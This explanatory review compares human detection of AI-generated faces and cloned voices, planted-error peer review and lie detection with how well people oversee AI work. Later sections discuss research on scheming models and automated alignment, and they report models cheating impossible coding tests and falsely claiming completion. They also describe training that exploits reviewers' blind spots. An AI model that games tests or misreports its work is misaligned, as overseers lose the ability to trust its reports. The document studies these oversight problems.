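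An impostor at a border has to find a passport whose owner looks similar, but the process that produces an AI-made face selects for looking real. Many of the faces in these experiments came from generative adversarial networks, which pair two neural networks. One makes images of faces, and the other is trained to tell them from real photographs. Over many rounds of training, the first network's images become harder for the second to detect, much as training on reviewers' approval pushes language models towards answers that reviewers like. Anyone who wants to deceive people can then make several faces and keep the most convincing.

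### Faces of people who do not exist

*Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested 283 super-recognisers and 381 people with typical face-recognition ability. In the first experiment, participants viewed 80 photographs of real people and 80 faces made with the generator StyleGAN3, and decided one at a time whether each face was real. Untrained super-recognisers labelled 41% of the synthetic faces correctly, and untrained typical viewers 31%.

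Separate groups first had about five minutes of training. They saw six synthetic faces with visible flaws, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, and then practised on ten faces with feedback. Trained super-recognisers labelled 64% of the synthetic faces correctly, and trained typical viewers labelled 51% correctly.

These percentages leave out how often people called real faces fake. We can estimate that rate from the average sensitivity (d′) and criterion that Gray and colleagues report for each group.

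| Group | Synthetic faces called fake | Real faces called fake (estimate) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical viewers, untrained | 31% | 46% | −0.49 |
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 41% | 37% | 0.02 |
| Typical viewers, trained | 51% | 51% | −0.07 |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 37% | 0.74 |

Untrained typical viewers called real faces fake more often than they called fake faces fake. Their negative d′ means that they could perceive some difference between the two but misinterpreted it, so they would have beaten chance by reversing all their answers. The untrained super-recognisers could not tell real faces from fake ones at all, so their only advantage over typical viewers was that the fakes did not mislead them.

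Training raised sensitivity by roughly the same amount in both groups. Typical viewers rose to the level of guessing, although they now caught half of the fakes, and super-recognisers rose above it. Gray and colleagues argue that super-recognisers must normally rely on something other than visible flaws, because if they already looked for flaws, a lesson about flaws should have helped them less than it helped typical viewers.

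In the second experiment, new participants saw a real face and a synthetic face together and picked the fake. Untrained typical viewers were right 42% of the time and untrained super-recognisers 54%. With training, typical viewers reached 48% and super-recognisers 64%. Typical viewers found the synthetic faces more convincing. A general tendency to answer "real" cannot explain the 42% score, because every pair contained one face of each kind.

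### Unusually average faces

Miller, Steward and colleagues had already found in *AI Hyperrealism* that people judged White AI-made faces to be human more often than they did real human faces. The people who made the most errors were also the most confident.

One explanation is that the synthetic faces are too average. Psychologists sometimes describe faces as points in a space, with the average face in the middle and distinctive faces further out. Most real people are close to average on any one feature, so a generator's training data contains many such features, and the generator tends to reproduce them. The resulting faces seem familiar, which viewers take as a sign that they are real.

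In *Too good to be true*, Dunn, White and colleagues tested this explanation with 36 super-recognisers and 89 motivated people whose face recognition was above average but not exceptional. The participants judged 200 White faces, half of them synthetic, according to Dolan (2026) in *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces*. The super-recognisers were right 57.3% of the time and the others 50.7%. The super-recognisers also beat a more typical sample by 15%. If that means percentage points, the typical sample scored about 42%, below chance, as in Gray and colleagues' experiments.

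In neural networks trained to identify faces, the synthetic faces were closer to the average face than the real ones were. Super-recognisers were more likely to call a face fake when it was close to the average, but the comparison group was not. So super-recognisers seem to correctly treat averageness as a sign of a fake, though this helped them only a little. Their lead over the comparison group was much smaller than on tests of matching real faces, and some people in that group did better than some super-recognisers.

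Super-recognisers were more often right when they felt sure, while the comparison group's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy. Combining the answers of eight super-recognisers improved accuracy, but combining the comparison group's answers did not, because averaging can't produce knowledge that nobody in the group has.

In the Australian National University release *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026), the researchers attribute much of this confidence to signs that used to work, such as distorted teeth or glasses that merge into the face. Before the test, they had removed images with obvious flaws, as a careful fraudster would. The release also suggests that people cannot easily learn to spot AI faces.

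Less than five months later, some of the same researchers reported that people had learned it. In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) asked 45 people to focus on their overall impressions of faces instead of looking for flaws. ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) lists the six qualities used in the training: distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. The trainers did not tell participants how to use these qualities. On faces from outside the training, everybody improved, average accuracy nearly doubled, and the best participants were almost perfect. Participants' confidence began to match their accuracy only after training.

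A control group that took the test twice without training ruled out practice as the explanation. A Canadian team repeated the result online, and UVic's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* reports that participants in that study improved by nearly 30% after less than an hour of training.

This worked much better than the courses for passport and police staff, perhaps because it corrected a simple mistake. Accuracy can nearly double only if it starts at about half or lower, so these people probably began at or below chance. They may have already noticed how average the synthetic faces were but taken it as a sign of a real person. If so, they only had to learn to treat it as a sign of a fake, while passport officers have no such simple correction to make.

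### Whether the lesson lasts

The researchers have not yet shown that the training works on faces from other generators, or that its benefits last. Dawel and colleagues used StyleGAN faces, and Dunn and colleagues used StyleGAN2. The newest version in any of these studies, StyleGAN3, dates from 2021.

*Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that it will transfer. The study used faces from Adobe Firefly, which relies on a different method called diffusion. Its 172 participants saw each face for less than three seconds and judged 65.5% of them correctly. They did not rate the synthetic faces as more real than the real ones, but did rate them as slightly more distinctive. Somebody who had learned to distrust average faces might therefore have done worse on this test.

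Newer fakes are not necessarily easier to spot. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT to generate images of invented people, each matched to a real photograph in background, lighting and general appearance. Their 110 participants caught only about 20% of the invented faces and averaged 43% correct overall. A viewer who does well against one generator may have learned only the patterns in that generator's images.

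### When the viewer knows the face

Kramer and colleagues then made fake photographs of 100 celebrities. For each image, participants saw the celebrity's name, decided whether the photograph was real, and rated how well they had known the person's face beforehand.

Knowing a celebrity's face helped viewers accept real photographs as real. Their estimated accuracy on these rose from 59% for the least familiar celebrities to 79% for the most familiar. On fakes, it went from 34% to 29%, so familiarity did not help and may have hurt slightly. This makes sense if knowing a face means knowing how it can vary. A viewer can tell that an image is within the range of an actor's appearance, but a good fake is within that range too.

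The researchers next gave a new group two other photographs of the celebrity, both labelled as real. Overall accuracy rose from 52% to 58%. People caught 56% of the fakes, up from 32%, but accepted only 62% of the real photographs, down from 70%. Sensitivity rose only from 0.10 to 0.46, and much of the change came from people being more willing to say "fake".

### Cloned voices

For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) recorded 220 Americans and cloned each voice with a commercial service from ElevenLabs, whose software produced a fake call from President Biden to New Hampshire voters in 2024. They then asked different groups of listeners two questions about the same set of voices.

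The first group of 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and decided whether the speaker was the same, without being told that some clips might be artificial. The median listener said "same" for every pair of real clips from one person, and for only 11% of pairs from two people who sounded alike. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener said "same" for 83% of pairs. These answers don't clearly show poor listening, because a clone is supposed to sound like the speaker.

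The second group of 300 heard one clip at a time and decided whether it was real or AI-generated. They were right about 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones. So people who could tell similar speakers apart quite well would mostly accept a clone as the same person, and people listening for clones still missed about four in ten.

Outside an experiment, people may not ask the second question. In *Assessing the Human Ability to Recognize Synthetic Speech in Ordinary Conversation*, Prudký, Firc and Malinka exposed people to a fraudulent AI-made voice message without warning them, and nobody reacted to it. Only one person later recalled noticing anything specific. After the researchers explained the experiment, 83.9% correctly identified the fake message.

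But people who expect fakes can become too suspicious of real voices. Müller and Choong ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged whether clips came from real speakers or from one of 138 speech systems, and compared the results with a similar game from 2021. Accuracy on fakes barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, while accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Some of the real clips came from newer collections, which may explain part of the fall.

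Müller and Choong's figures suggest that listeners have become both more sceptical and worse at hearing the signs of synthesis, although the two conclude that only scepticism has increased. Greater scepticism alone would have led listeners to catch more fakes than before, but they caught slightly fewer. Applying the signal detection formulas to the averages gives a fall in d′ from about 1.2 to 0.9 and a small shift towards answering "fake". The overall average also includes many older systems, and listeners caught only 61% of fakes from commercial services.

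Participants in Ivory and colleagues' study did fairly well with faces but were right about only 54% of voices. People who were good with faces were not reliably better with voices. Participants' confidence gave some indication of whether they were right about a face, but almost none for a voice. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* that clones can sound as real as human voices but, unlike some synthetic faces, not more real.

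Listeners may pick up differences between real and synthetic speech but fail to use them when judging what is fake. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark any part of a clip that sounded artificial. They scored below chance on wholly synthetic speech, yet their ratings of how the voices sounded differed between real and synthetic clips. The scoring was harsh because it counted everything a listener left unmarked as judged genuine.

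### Two forensic voice examiners

A criminal court would not normally rely on casual listeners. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (Malinka, Firc and colleagues, 2026) tested two of the three people who routinely did this kind of forensic voice comparison in the Czech Republic.

The researchers used four-sentence recordings of nine English-speaking and four Czech public figures. Some recordings were genuine, some were entirely synthetic, and some had one genuine sentence replaced with a synthetic one. Half of the fakes came from YourTTS, an open-source system from 2022, and half from a 2024 version of ElevenLabs. Both systems needed only about three minutes of a person's speech.

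Both examiners first judged each sentence by ear, without their usual tools or a trusted recording of the speaker. Together they caught 94% of the sentences in the older full clones in English and 84% in Czech, compared with 65% and 63% for the newer full clones. They work in Czech, so difficulty with a foreign language cannot fully explain why they missed the newer clones. The two examiners' individual results differed greatly, as shown here for the Czech recordings.

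| Sentences judged correctly | Examiner A | Examiner B |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine recordings | 16 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Older full clones | 13 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Newer full clones | 4 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

On the genuine recordings and newer clones combined, A was right 20 times out of 32 and B 21 times. With the usual adjustment for perfect scores, d′ is about 1.2 for A and 1.4 for B, but their criteria are far apart, with A leaning toward "genuine" and B toward "fake". These values are very rough because there were so few sentences, all from the same four speakers. Still, A would probably have told a court that most of the newer clones were genuine, and B that most of the genuine speech was fake.

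The examiners made 46 errors in Czech between them, but none with high certainty and only two with medium certainty. They might have avoided most of these errors in a court report that allowed the answer "I cannot tell".

Malinka and colleagues also compared the examiners with 82 ordinary listeners who heard the same English recordings. They used a score that combines the share of fakes a listener catches with the share of "fake" verdicts that are right. The examiners did much better on the newer full clones (0.79 against 0.48), but worse when the older system had generated only one of the four sentences (0.68 against 0.90).

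### With a trusted recording

Examiner A then worked through the 20 Czech recordings as casework, comparing each with a separate, genuine recording of the same speaker. The examiner listened to the recordings, measured features such as pitch, and used software that returns a likelihood ratio, where a value above 1 supports "same speaker". The examiner knew that some recordings might be synthetic and had been told to consider this in each conclusion.

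| Czech recordings (four of each) | Likelihood ratios | Flagged as possibly synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.1 to 388 | 0 |
| Older full clones | all below 1 | 4 |
| Newer full clones | 0.002, 4.6, 14.9 and 32.7 | 2 |
| Older clone of one sentence | 215 for one recording | 4 |
| Newer clone of one sentence | 6.6 to 85.7 | 1 |

The examiner did not flag the two newer full clones with the highest ratios, 14.9 and 32.7, which were both within the range for genuine recordings. The examiner missed the second even though its average pitch was well above that of the speaker's real voice (114 hertz against 88). When only one sentence was fake, the three genuine sentences probably kept the ratio high. Careful listening sometimes made up for this, as when the examiner noticed a suspicious few seconds in the recording with a ratio of 215.

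The comparison could not settle the matter because the likelihood ratio weighs only whether the known speaker or another speaker made the recording. A machine imitating the known speaker fits neither possibility, and the better the imitation, the more it will resemble a recording the known speaker made. More sensitive voice comparison would therefore help only while clones remain imperfect. The trusted recording can help show that a voice sounds like hers without showing that she said the words.

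This study shows that such failures can happen, but not how often. Only two examiners took part, only one did the casework, and the Czech recordings came from four people. The newer clones date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how examiners would do against current ones. Examiners might also do worse in a real case, where nobody would have told them that some of the recordings were fake.

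Malinka and colleagues recommend that examiners report separate conclusions about whose voice it is and whether a person or a machine produced it. They would allow a score from detection software to inform the second conclusion only if the laboratory has tested the software on recordings like those in the case, including the language, the line quality and, as far as possible, the kind of cloning system. If the laboratory cannot do this testing, the examiner should tell the court that the evidence about the recording's origin is inconclusive, however strongly the voice matches.

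## Do findings about faces and voices carry over to judging AI output?

We can use them to predict where human judgement of AI output is likely to fail, but not how often. Nobody in the matching studies was reviewing a computer program or a research report, so applying the findings to AI oversight takes an argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. The overseer does not know how good and bad work vary in the field.
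2. The overseer seldom gets feedback.
3. The overseer underestimates how hard the judgement is.
4. The overseer will therefore miss many errors without noticing.

The matching studies strongly support the claim that people make mistakes when they are unfamiliar with what they are judging. British students who didn't know two Dutch celebrities split photographs of them into many piles, while people who knew the women sorted the same photographs almost perfectly. The studies don't establish whether a particular overseer lacks this familiarity. An experienced programmer has seen a lot of good and bad code, while a manager who has never programmed has seen none.

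The evidence on feedback is weaker, even for faces, because White and colleagues had no group of passport officers who received feedback. How soon people who use AI get feedback depends on the task. A programmer finds out at once when a program crashes, but someone who gets bad advice about a pension may not find out for thirty years.

The third premise is the least secure. Ritchie and colleagues found that people who know a face expect others to find it easy to match. By that reasoning, someone reviewing work in an unfamiliar subject should expect the review to be hard. If overseers underestimate the difficulty, something else must be misleading them, such as fluent writing that feels easy to follow. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), which discusses AI in university mathematics, argues that people who cannot gauge their own understanding cannot reliably catch plausible errors in fluent, confident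 output. That seems likely, but only experiments with people reading AI output can confirm it.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion goes a little beyond them. An overseer without feedback will probably not find out about the errors they miss, but the number they miss also depends on how many errors the work contains and how visible those errors are.

### Taking the work apart

People judge most faces at a glance, but they can check an argument or a program part by part, for example by looking up a fact, repeating a calculation or running the program on an input they choose. Forensic examiners also compare faces part by part, which helps them, but they still made mistakes on masked faces even with eight weeks to study them. Studying a photograph for longer cannot recover detail that the camera did not record, whereas a reviewer who runs a program again on a new input gets new evidence.

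Checking an answer can also be easier than producing one. Finding two large numbers that multiply to give a third may be very hard, but anyone with a calculator can check the answer. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces this idea to psychology, which distinguishes recalling an answer from recognising it, and to computer science, which distinguishes finding a solution from checking one.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) looked for the same advantage in language models working on advanced mathematics. Three models wrote solutions, then judged their own solutions step by step, and human annotators decided which steps were correct. On all but a few problems, the share of steps a model judged correctly was larger than the share it had written correctly. However, this comparison overstates how well the models check. A model that approved every step would be right only about the steps it had written correctly,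 so the two shares would be equal even though it had checked nothing. On a problem where most steps were wrong, a model could score higher at judging than at writing by rejecting every step.

Checking answers does not always have an advantage over producing them. *The Future of Facts* cites one study that found no such advantage on a set of factual questions, and another in which models were better at producing answers than at checking them.

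*Ascertaining Learning* suggests that the difference arises because only some problems have an easy way to check the answer. A student can test the solution to an equation by substituting it back in. But deciding whether an exponential or a logistic curve is the right model of some growth process takes about as much competence as building the model, and often more. People are most tempted to use AI for work of this second kind.

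*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets out three conditions for a good check. It must track the truth, take much less effort than producing the work, and keep working when a developer trains a model to pass it. According to the paper, such checks exist today only in formal areas, such as running programs or applying the rules of a game, and human raters fail the third condition if the training is intense enough.

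A program that runs correctly may still not do what its author says. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) separates a researcher's claim, the artefact a computer runs, and the resulting verdict. Suppose researchers claim that a drug helps all patients, but their script analyses only the younger ones. The software returns a correct result for them, and no tool warns the reader that the claim was about everyone. The Czech voice examiner had a similar problem with cloned voices.

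People may also not use the checks available to them. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) describes users tediously checking coding agents' work by hand. Unit tests, which automatically check small parts of a program, often don't suit the task or the user's expertise.

### A narrow skill

Matching strangers' faces may be too narrow a skill for us to learn much from it about other kinds of checking. Tree, Jones and Kramer (2025), in *Upright and inverted unfamiliar face-matching tasks*, reanalysed the scores of 133 people who had matched faces by identity or by emotion, both upright and upside down. Participants saw the faces together, saw them one after the other, or sorted six faces by similarity to a seventh.

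The researchers used factor analysis to look for a few underlying abilities behind many scores. They found three, one for each format, and no sign of a general ability to match faces. They also cite correlations of only 0.18 to 0.44 between five established matching tests. Tree and colleagues conclude that such tests are a poor measure of how well people recognise faces in everyday life, though they still consider them relevant to jobs like passport control.

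Choosing AI reviewers by their face-matching scores would therefore be a mistake. But these correlations only compare how people rank on different tests. They could be close to zero even if everyone found every test hard, so they do not show that the lack of a reference matters only for faces. Some of the correlations may also be low because the tests are unreliable. If people's scores on a test change a lot from day to day, those scores cannot correlate strongly with anything.

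### Why AI errors may be harder to find

An impostor cannot adjust his face to suit the mistakes that officers make, but developers train AI models on reviewers' approval, which can favour output that suits reviewers' mistakes. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, makes this point about training as part of a longer argument. The paper considers a plan in which AI agents gradually take over alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. At each stage, agents and people together estimate the probability that the next model is not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimated probability is high enough, the developer deploys that model, which then helps to assess its successor.

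Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents are not trying to sabotage the research. Their argument has five steps:

1. Assessing safety involves tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.
2. Agents trained on that judgement will make systematic errors that reviewers do not catch.
3. These errors will be harder to find than the errors in human research.
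4. Researchers cannot rely on trial and error, because an overoptimistic assessment could put a dangerous system into use before anyone finds the mistake.
5. Developers must therefore train agents to do these tasks reliably the first time, and nobody yet knows how.

Deciding what a test shows is one task of the kind described in step 1. Researchers cannot safely test a model by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they test it in artificial settings and judge how far the results apply elsewhere. Combining evidence is another such task. Suppose ten papers suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, the probability that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on a single assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, the probability that all ten are misleading is 20%.

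As an example of experts being wrong together, Bowkis and colleagues cite nineteenth-century physicists' widespread belief in the aether, a substance that supposedly carried light. The example shows that such errors happen, but we can't use it to judge how common they are, because we remember the aether for being a mistake.

For step 2, Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests of models from spring 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of attempts. The testers could count these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible. The figures therefore show that models produce misleading work, but not that reviewers would miss it. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch.

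Step 3 rests mainly on the effect of training. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones, and training removes each kind in the same proportion. With some invented starting numbers, this happens:

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Errors reviewers catch | Errors reviewers miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 200 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| After training | 20 | 80 | 34 | 66 |

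The work has improved and fewer errors get through, but reviewers now catch about a third of the errors instead of two thirds. Because they find only 34, they may think little is wrong. Errors can become harder to find while the work gets better, so step 3 does not by itself make AI research less reliable than human research.

The outlook is worse if training also creates new errors that appeal to reviewers. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers optimised answers against a fixed model that stood in for the true measure of quality. The stand-in's score kept rising, but true quality peaked and then fell. The same paper simulated a milder case, in which a judge whose scores correlated at 0.5 with true quality picked the best of 4,096 answers. This judge achieved half the improvement a perfect judge would have. A weak judge can be useful if its mistakes are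 random, but training a model on its approval may produce answers that exploit those mistakes.

AI errors may also look unfamiliar. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that gives a test file a name containing the word "scheming", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A reviewer could fix this in seconds but might not think to look for it. Viewers of AI-made faces also looked for the wrong signs, but they improved after brief training, so reviewers may learn to recognize the mistakes AI agents make.

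Copies of one model share their training, so a second copy may repeat the first's mistakes, whereas a forensic examiner and an algorithm tend to make different ones. Bowkis and colleagues do not measure whether copies of a model share more of their errors than human researchers, who also share assumptions. They add that agents may produce more research than people can review carefully, and may eventually rely on arguments that no human can follow.

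AI oversight differs most from passport control at step 4. A country can let in an impostor and catch him later. Developers could do the same with a misaligned model only if it did small, visible harm first, giving them time to react before it did anything irreversible. Bowkis and colleagues say that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, so their argument is about more capable systems, for which there is no direct evidence yet.

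One proposed way to find out more is to have one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers and have another team try to find them. Medical researchers have been running a simpler version of this test since the 1990s.

### Errors planted in medical papers

A planted error is one that someone inserts on purpose to measure how many errors a checker catches. Godlee and colleagues (1998) planted eight in a paper that the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) was about to publish, then sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers, 221 of whom sent back a report. Smith (1997), in *Peer review*, reports that the median reviewer spotted two errors, nobody spotted more than five, and 16% spotted none. The researchers hid the authors' names from some reviewers and asked some to sign their reports, but neither change affected how many errors the reviewers found.

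Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect?*, ran a larger experiment with 607 BMJ reviewers. They planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers. Reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the major errors in the three papers, or about 30%. Houghton (2022), in *Keep calm and carry on*, reports that they also found about one of the five minor errors in each paper.

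Some of the reviewers had training between the first paper and the second. ASAPbio, which promotes changes in scientific publishing, reports that trained reviewers at first found more major errors than untrained ones, but that the benefit was no longer apparent six months later.

Reviewers may notice more errors than they report. In a letter in Times Higher Education, a reviewer who took part in a BMJ experiment with eight planted errors described listing three fatal flaws, offering to look for more if the editors wanted, and stopping there. But reviewers who did not recommend rejection had less reason to stop early, and Schroter and colleagues found that they reported fewer errors than those who did. Fewer than 40% of them mentioned the flaw that reviewers found most often, a biased way of assigning patients to treatments, compared with more than 60% of those who recommended rejection.

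These results suggest that knowing the field is not enough to solve the problem. Most of the reviewers had presumably read many good and bad medical papers, although Houghton notes that some may not have known randomised trials well. Reviewers who know what to look for can still miss errors because they are short of time or because nobody tells them what they missed.

Practice alone doesn't seem to help much either. The Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997) include a study of 286 pairs of reviews in which how many papers reviewers refereed each year had no detectable effect on the quality of their reviews. White and colleagues found something similar for passport officers' years of service. The peer review study relied on editors' and authors' judgments of quality, though, and not on a count of planted errors.

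The planted-error experiments are a better guide to reviewing AI research reports than to reviewing AI programs, because a reviewer can run a program. The experiments also counted the errors reviewers found but not their complaints about sound work, so we cannot calculate the reviewers' sensitivity (d′).

### Lies told by strangers

Lie detection research measures both kinds of mistake, believing a lie and doubting a truth. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without training or special equipment. In a typical study, about 40 people judged 16 short statements, each from a different stranger.

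On average, people judged correctly whether someone was lying 54% of the time, where guessing would usually give 50%. They correctly identified 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies. Their average d′ was 0.24, compared with about 2 for the students in Egypt who matched a stranger to a single photograph. Results were consistent across groups. The highest group average was 73%, and Bond and DePaulo think random variation explains most of the unusually high scores.

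Professional experience did not help here either, as police officers, judges and others whose work exposes them to lies did no better than anyone else in 20 direct comparisons. Seeing or hearing the speaker beforehand raised accuracy from 52% to 56%, and Bond and DePaulo report that even people who had known the speaker for a long time scored within a few points of 50%. Knowing how somebody varies evidently helps much less with spotting lies than with recognising a face.

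*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) considers whether such poor results arise because people rely on the wrong signs or because lies give few useful signs. Reviewers of AI output could have either problem. If they look for the wrong signs, they can learn better ones, as people did with AI-made faces. But an invented court case can read exactly like a real one, and then a reviewer has to look it up.

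Bond and DePaulo cite a study in which people described how they had discovered a lie in ordinary life. They rarely mentioned how the liar had behaved at the time. They usually found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from other people. The laboratory results therefore show how well people judge a statement on the spot, not how many lies are never discovered.

### Predictions for AI oversight

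The share of faults that people miss varies widely between these tasks. The Sydney passport officers accepted 14% of the false photographs in the live test, people judging strangers missed 53% of the lies, and the BMJ reviewers failed to report about 70% of the major errors. Averaging these figures would not give an error rate for AI oversight, because each depends on the faults the researchers chose, the time people had and how readily they objected.

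The studies suggest that reviewers will miss more errors in AI work when they can't test it or look anything up. They also suggest that years of reviewing will add little skill if nobody tells reviewers what they missed, and that a second copy of the same model will catch fewer of the remaining errors than an equally skilled checker that makes different mistakes. Any of these predictions could be wrong, and researchers can test them by giving people AI work with known faults.

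## How many errors do people catch in AI work they could not have done themselves?

In four recent experiments, people caught between 38% and 49% of the errors in AI work, and they often felt sure of work that was wrong. The researchers could count the misses because they knew the right answers or had planted the errors. Participants ranged from people who knew almost nothing about the subject to programmers checking short functions that many of them could have written.

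### Questioning a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that few people know. In their first experiment, 192 people in Britain answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They first answered alone and were right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for about seven minutes per question. They could not look anything up.

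The researchers chose each person's four questions so that the model answered three correctly when asked directly. They told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always. After questioning it, participants answered 71% of the questions correctly, compared with the 75% they would have scored by copying its direct answers.

Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them (38%) ended up with the right answer. This figure slightly overstates their success, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model changed its answer during the conversation and supported the right one. In another 40, the participant drew out a contradiction, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. The other 12 were mostly slips and guesses. The overall score implies that participants also rejected, or could not decide about, roughly 18% of the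 model's right answers.

These two rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6, which helps to explain why copying was so hard to beat. The formula for the criterion that gives the fewest mistakes works here too, with wrong and right answers in place of mismatches and matches:

c = ln(wrong ÷ right) / d′ = ln(0.25 ÷ 0.75) / 0.6 ≈ −1.8

If the theory's usual assumptions hold, a judge with this criterion rejects only about 2% of the right answers and 6% of the wrong ones, and scores 75.3%. So a judge with such low sensitivity can barely beat copying, and only by accepting nearly all the errors an overseer is supposed to catch.

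Half of the participants read two arguments by the model, one for each answer, before they questioned it. They were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. They did better than the others on the questions the model had got wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, so somebody should repeat it. Offering a bonus for good questioning made no clear difference.

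The second experiment gave people more time and access to the internet. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer and an explanation from GPT-4, a stronger model, then searched the web for about 20 minutes without using AI. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Half the participants also got a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer.

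People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%. Ten others only searched the web, without seeing the model's answers, and also averaged 73%. Their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and two of them beat all 106 of the people who had seen the model's answers. This comparison gives no sign that seeing the model's answers helped, but a group of ten is too small to show that people do better without the model.

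Searching the web made participants more confident in the model's answers, even wrong ones. This also happened among people who earned an extra $15 for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what we already believe. They suspect that finding support for any of the model's claims made participants more confident in its conclusion.

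One question shows how this could happen. People had to choose the better of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The translations differed by only one word. GPT-4's list of suggested checks included that word, but also whether the opening words meant "At the funeral, I". Both translations opened with those words, so checking them could make the model look reliable but could not help anyone choose.

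Participants in the face-matching experiments also deferred to wrong advice, but they had no way to look for more evidence. Recchia and colleagues' participants had 20 minutes and access to the whole web, and many seem to have used them to confirm what the model had told them. In the 2026 version of their paper, Recchia and colleagues caution that they tested only simple methods and that little can be concluded from their results about scalable oversight in general.

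### How a person and a model can beat both

Bowman and colleagues reported a more hopeful result in 2022. People who answered hard questions while talking to a model scored higher than the model or people working alone. The participants thought cross-examining the model had helped them find its weak points.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed about 400 of these conversations, all on questions from MMLU, a large test of factual knowledge. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended with the right answer and 5.6 in those that ended with the wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examination was exposing the model's errors, we might expect longer conversations to end in the right answer more often.

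This pattern suggests a simpler strategy, in which people answer the questions they know and copy the model on the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses the rest from four options, for a score of 55%. Suppose also that the model is right 65% of the time, both on the questions the person knows and on those they don't. If the person copies the model only when unsure, they score 40% plus 65% of the remaining 60%, or 79%. That is higher than either would score alone, even though the person has not found any mistakes in the model's work.

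The gain depends on the person knowing things that the model does not. If a better model knows everything the person knows, the same strategy scores exactly the same as the model alone, and the person cannot see any of the remaining errors.

However, conversation length is indirect evidence. People probably ask more about harder questions, which they would get wrong more often however well they questioned the model. Bowman and colleagues also tested reading comprehension, where conversation length was unrelated to accuracy. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people and models may have had different strengths on that task. They claim only that the simple strategy probably produced some of the gain. Their first experiment fits this account, since the participants knew little about the subjects and the advantage over the model disappeared.

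### Checks that could not reveal the fault

Programmers can check AI work more easily than someone reading a legal answer can, because they can run a program and see what it does. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people use this advantage. In the study, 36 people who knew at least basic Python each worked on six small tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code.

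In two of the six tasks, the researchers had planted a defect in the agent's program that broke one of the stated requirements but passed the automatic checks everyone had to run. They had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent about it.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was nearly as high for the programs with missed defects as for the ones they had fixed.

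One task was to add up a customer's charges, some of which the company had approved, refunded or cancelled. The agent's program ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example might not show this error, and testing a cancelled charge would not. But a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would get a wrong total instead of zero.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced what each participant did, which makes it possible to see where the checking failed.

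| What the participant did | Defects left in |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Added only general checks, such as asking the agent to check its own work | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Got a result that exposed the defect, but did not realise what it meant | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

In 34 of the 43 cases, the participant never ran a test that would have exposed the defect. In five, the evidence was on the screen but the participant missed the error. In the last four, the participant saw the error but did not correct it. Some of the 34 may also have read the faulty line without noticing anything wrong, so that group probably includes some failures to notice an error as well. Still, reading test results more carefully would have helped in at most five cases, whereas choosing better tests might have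 helped in many more.

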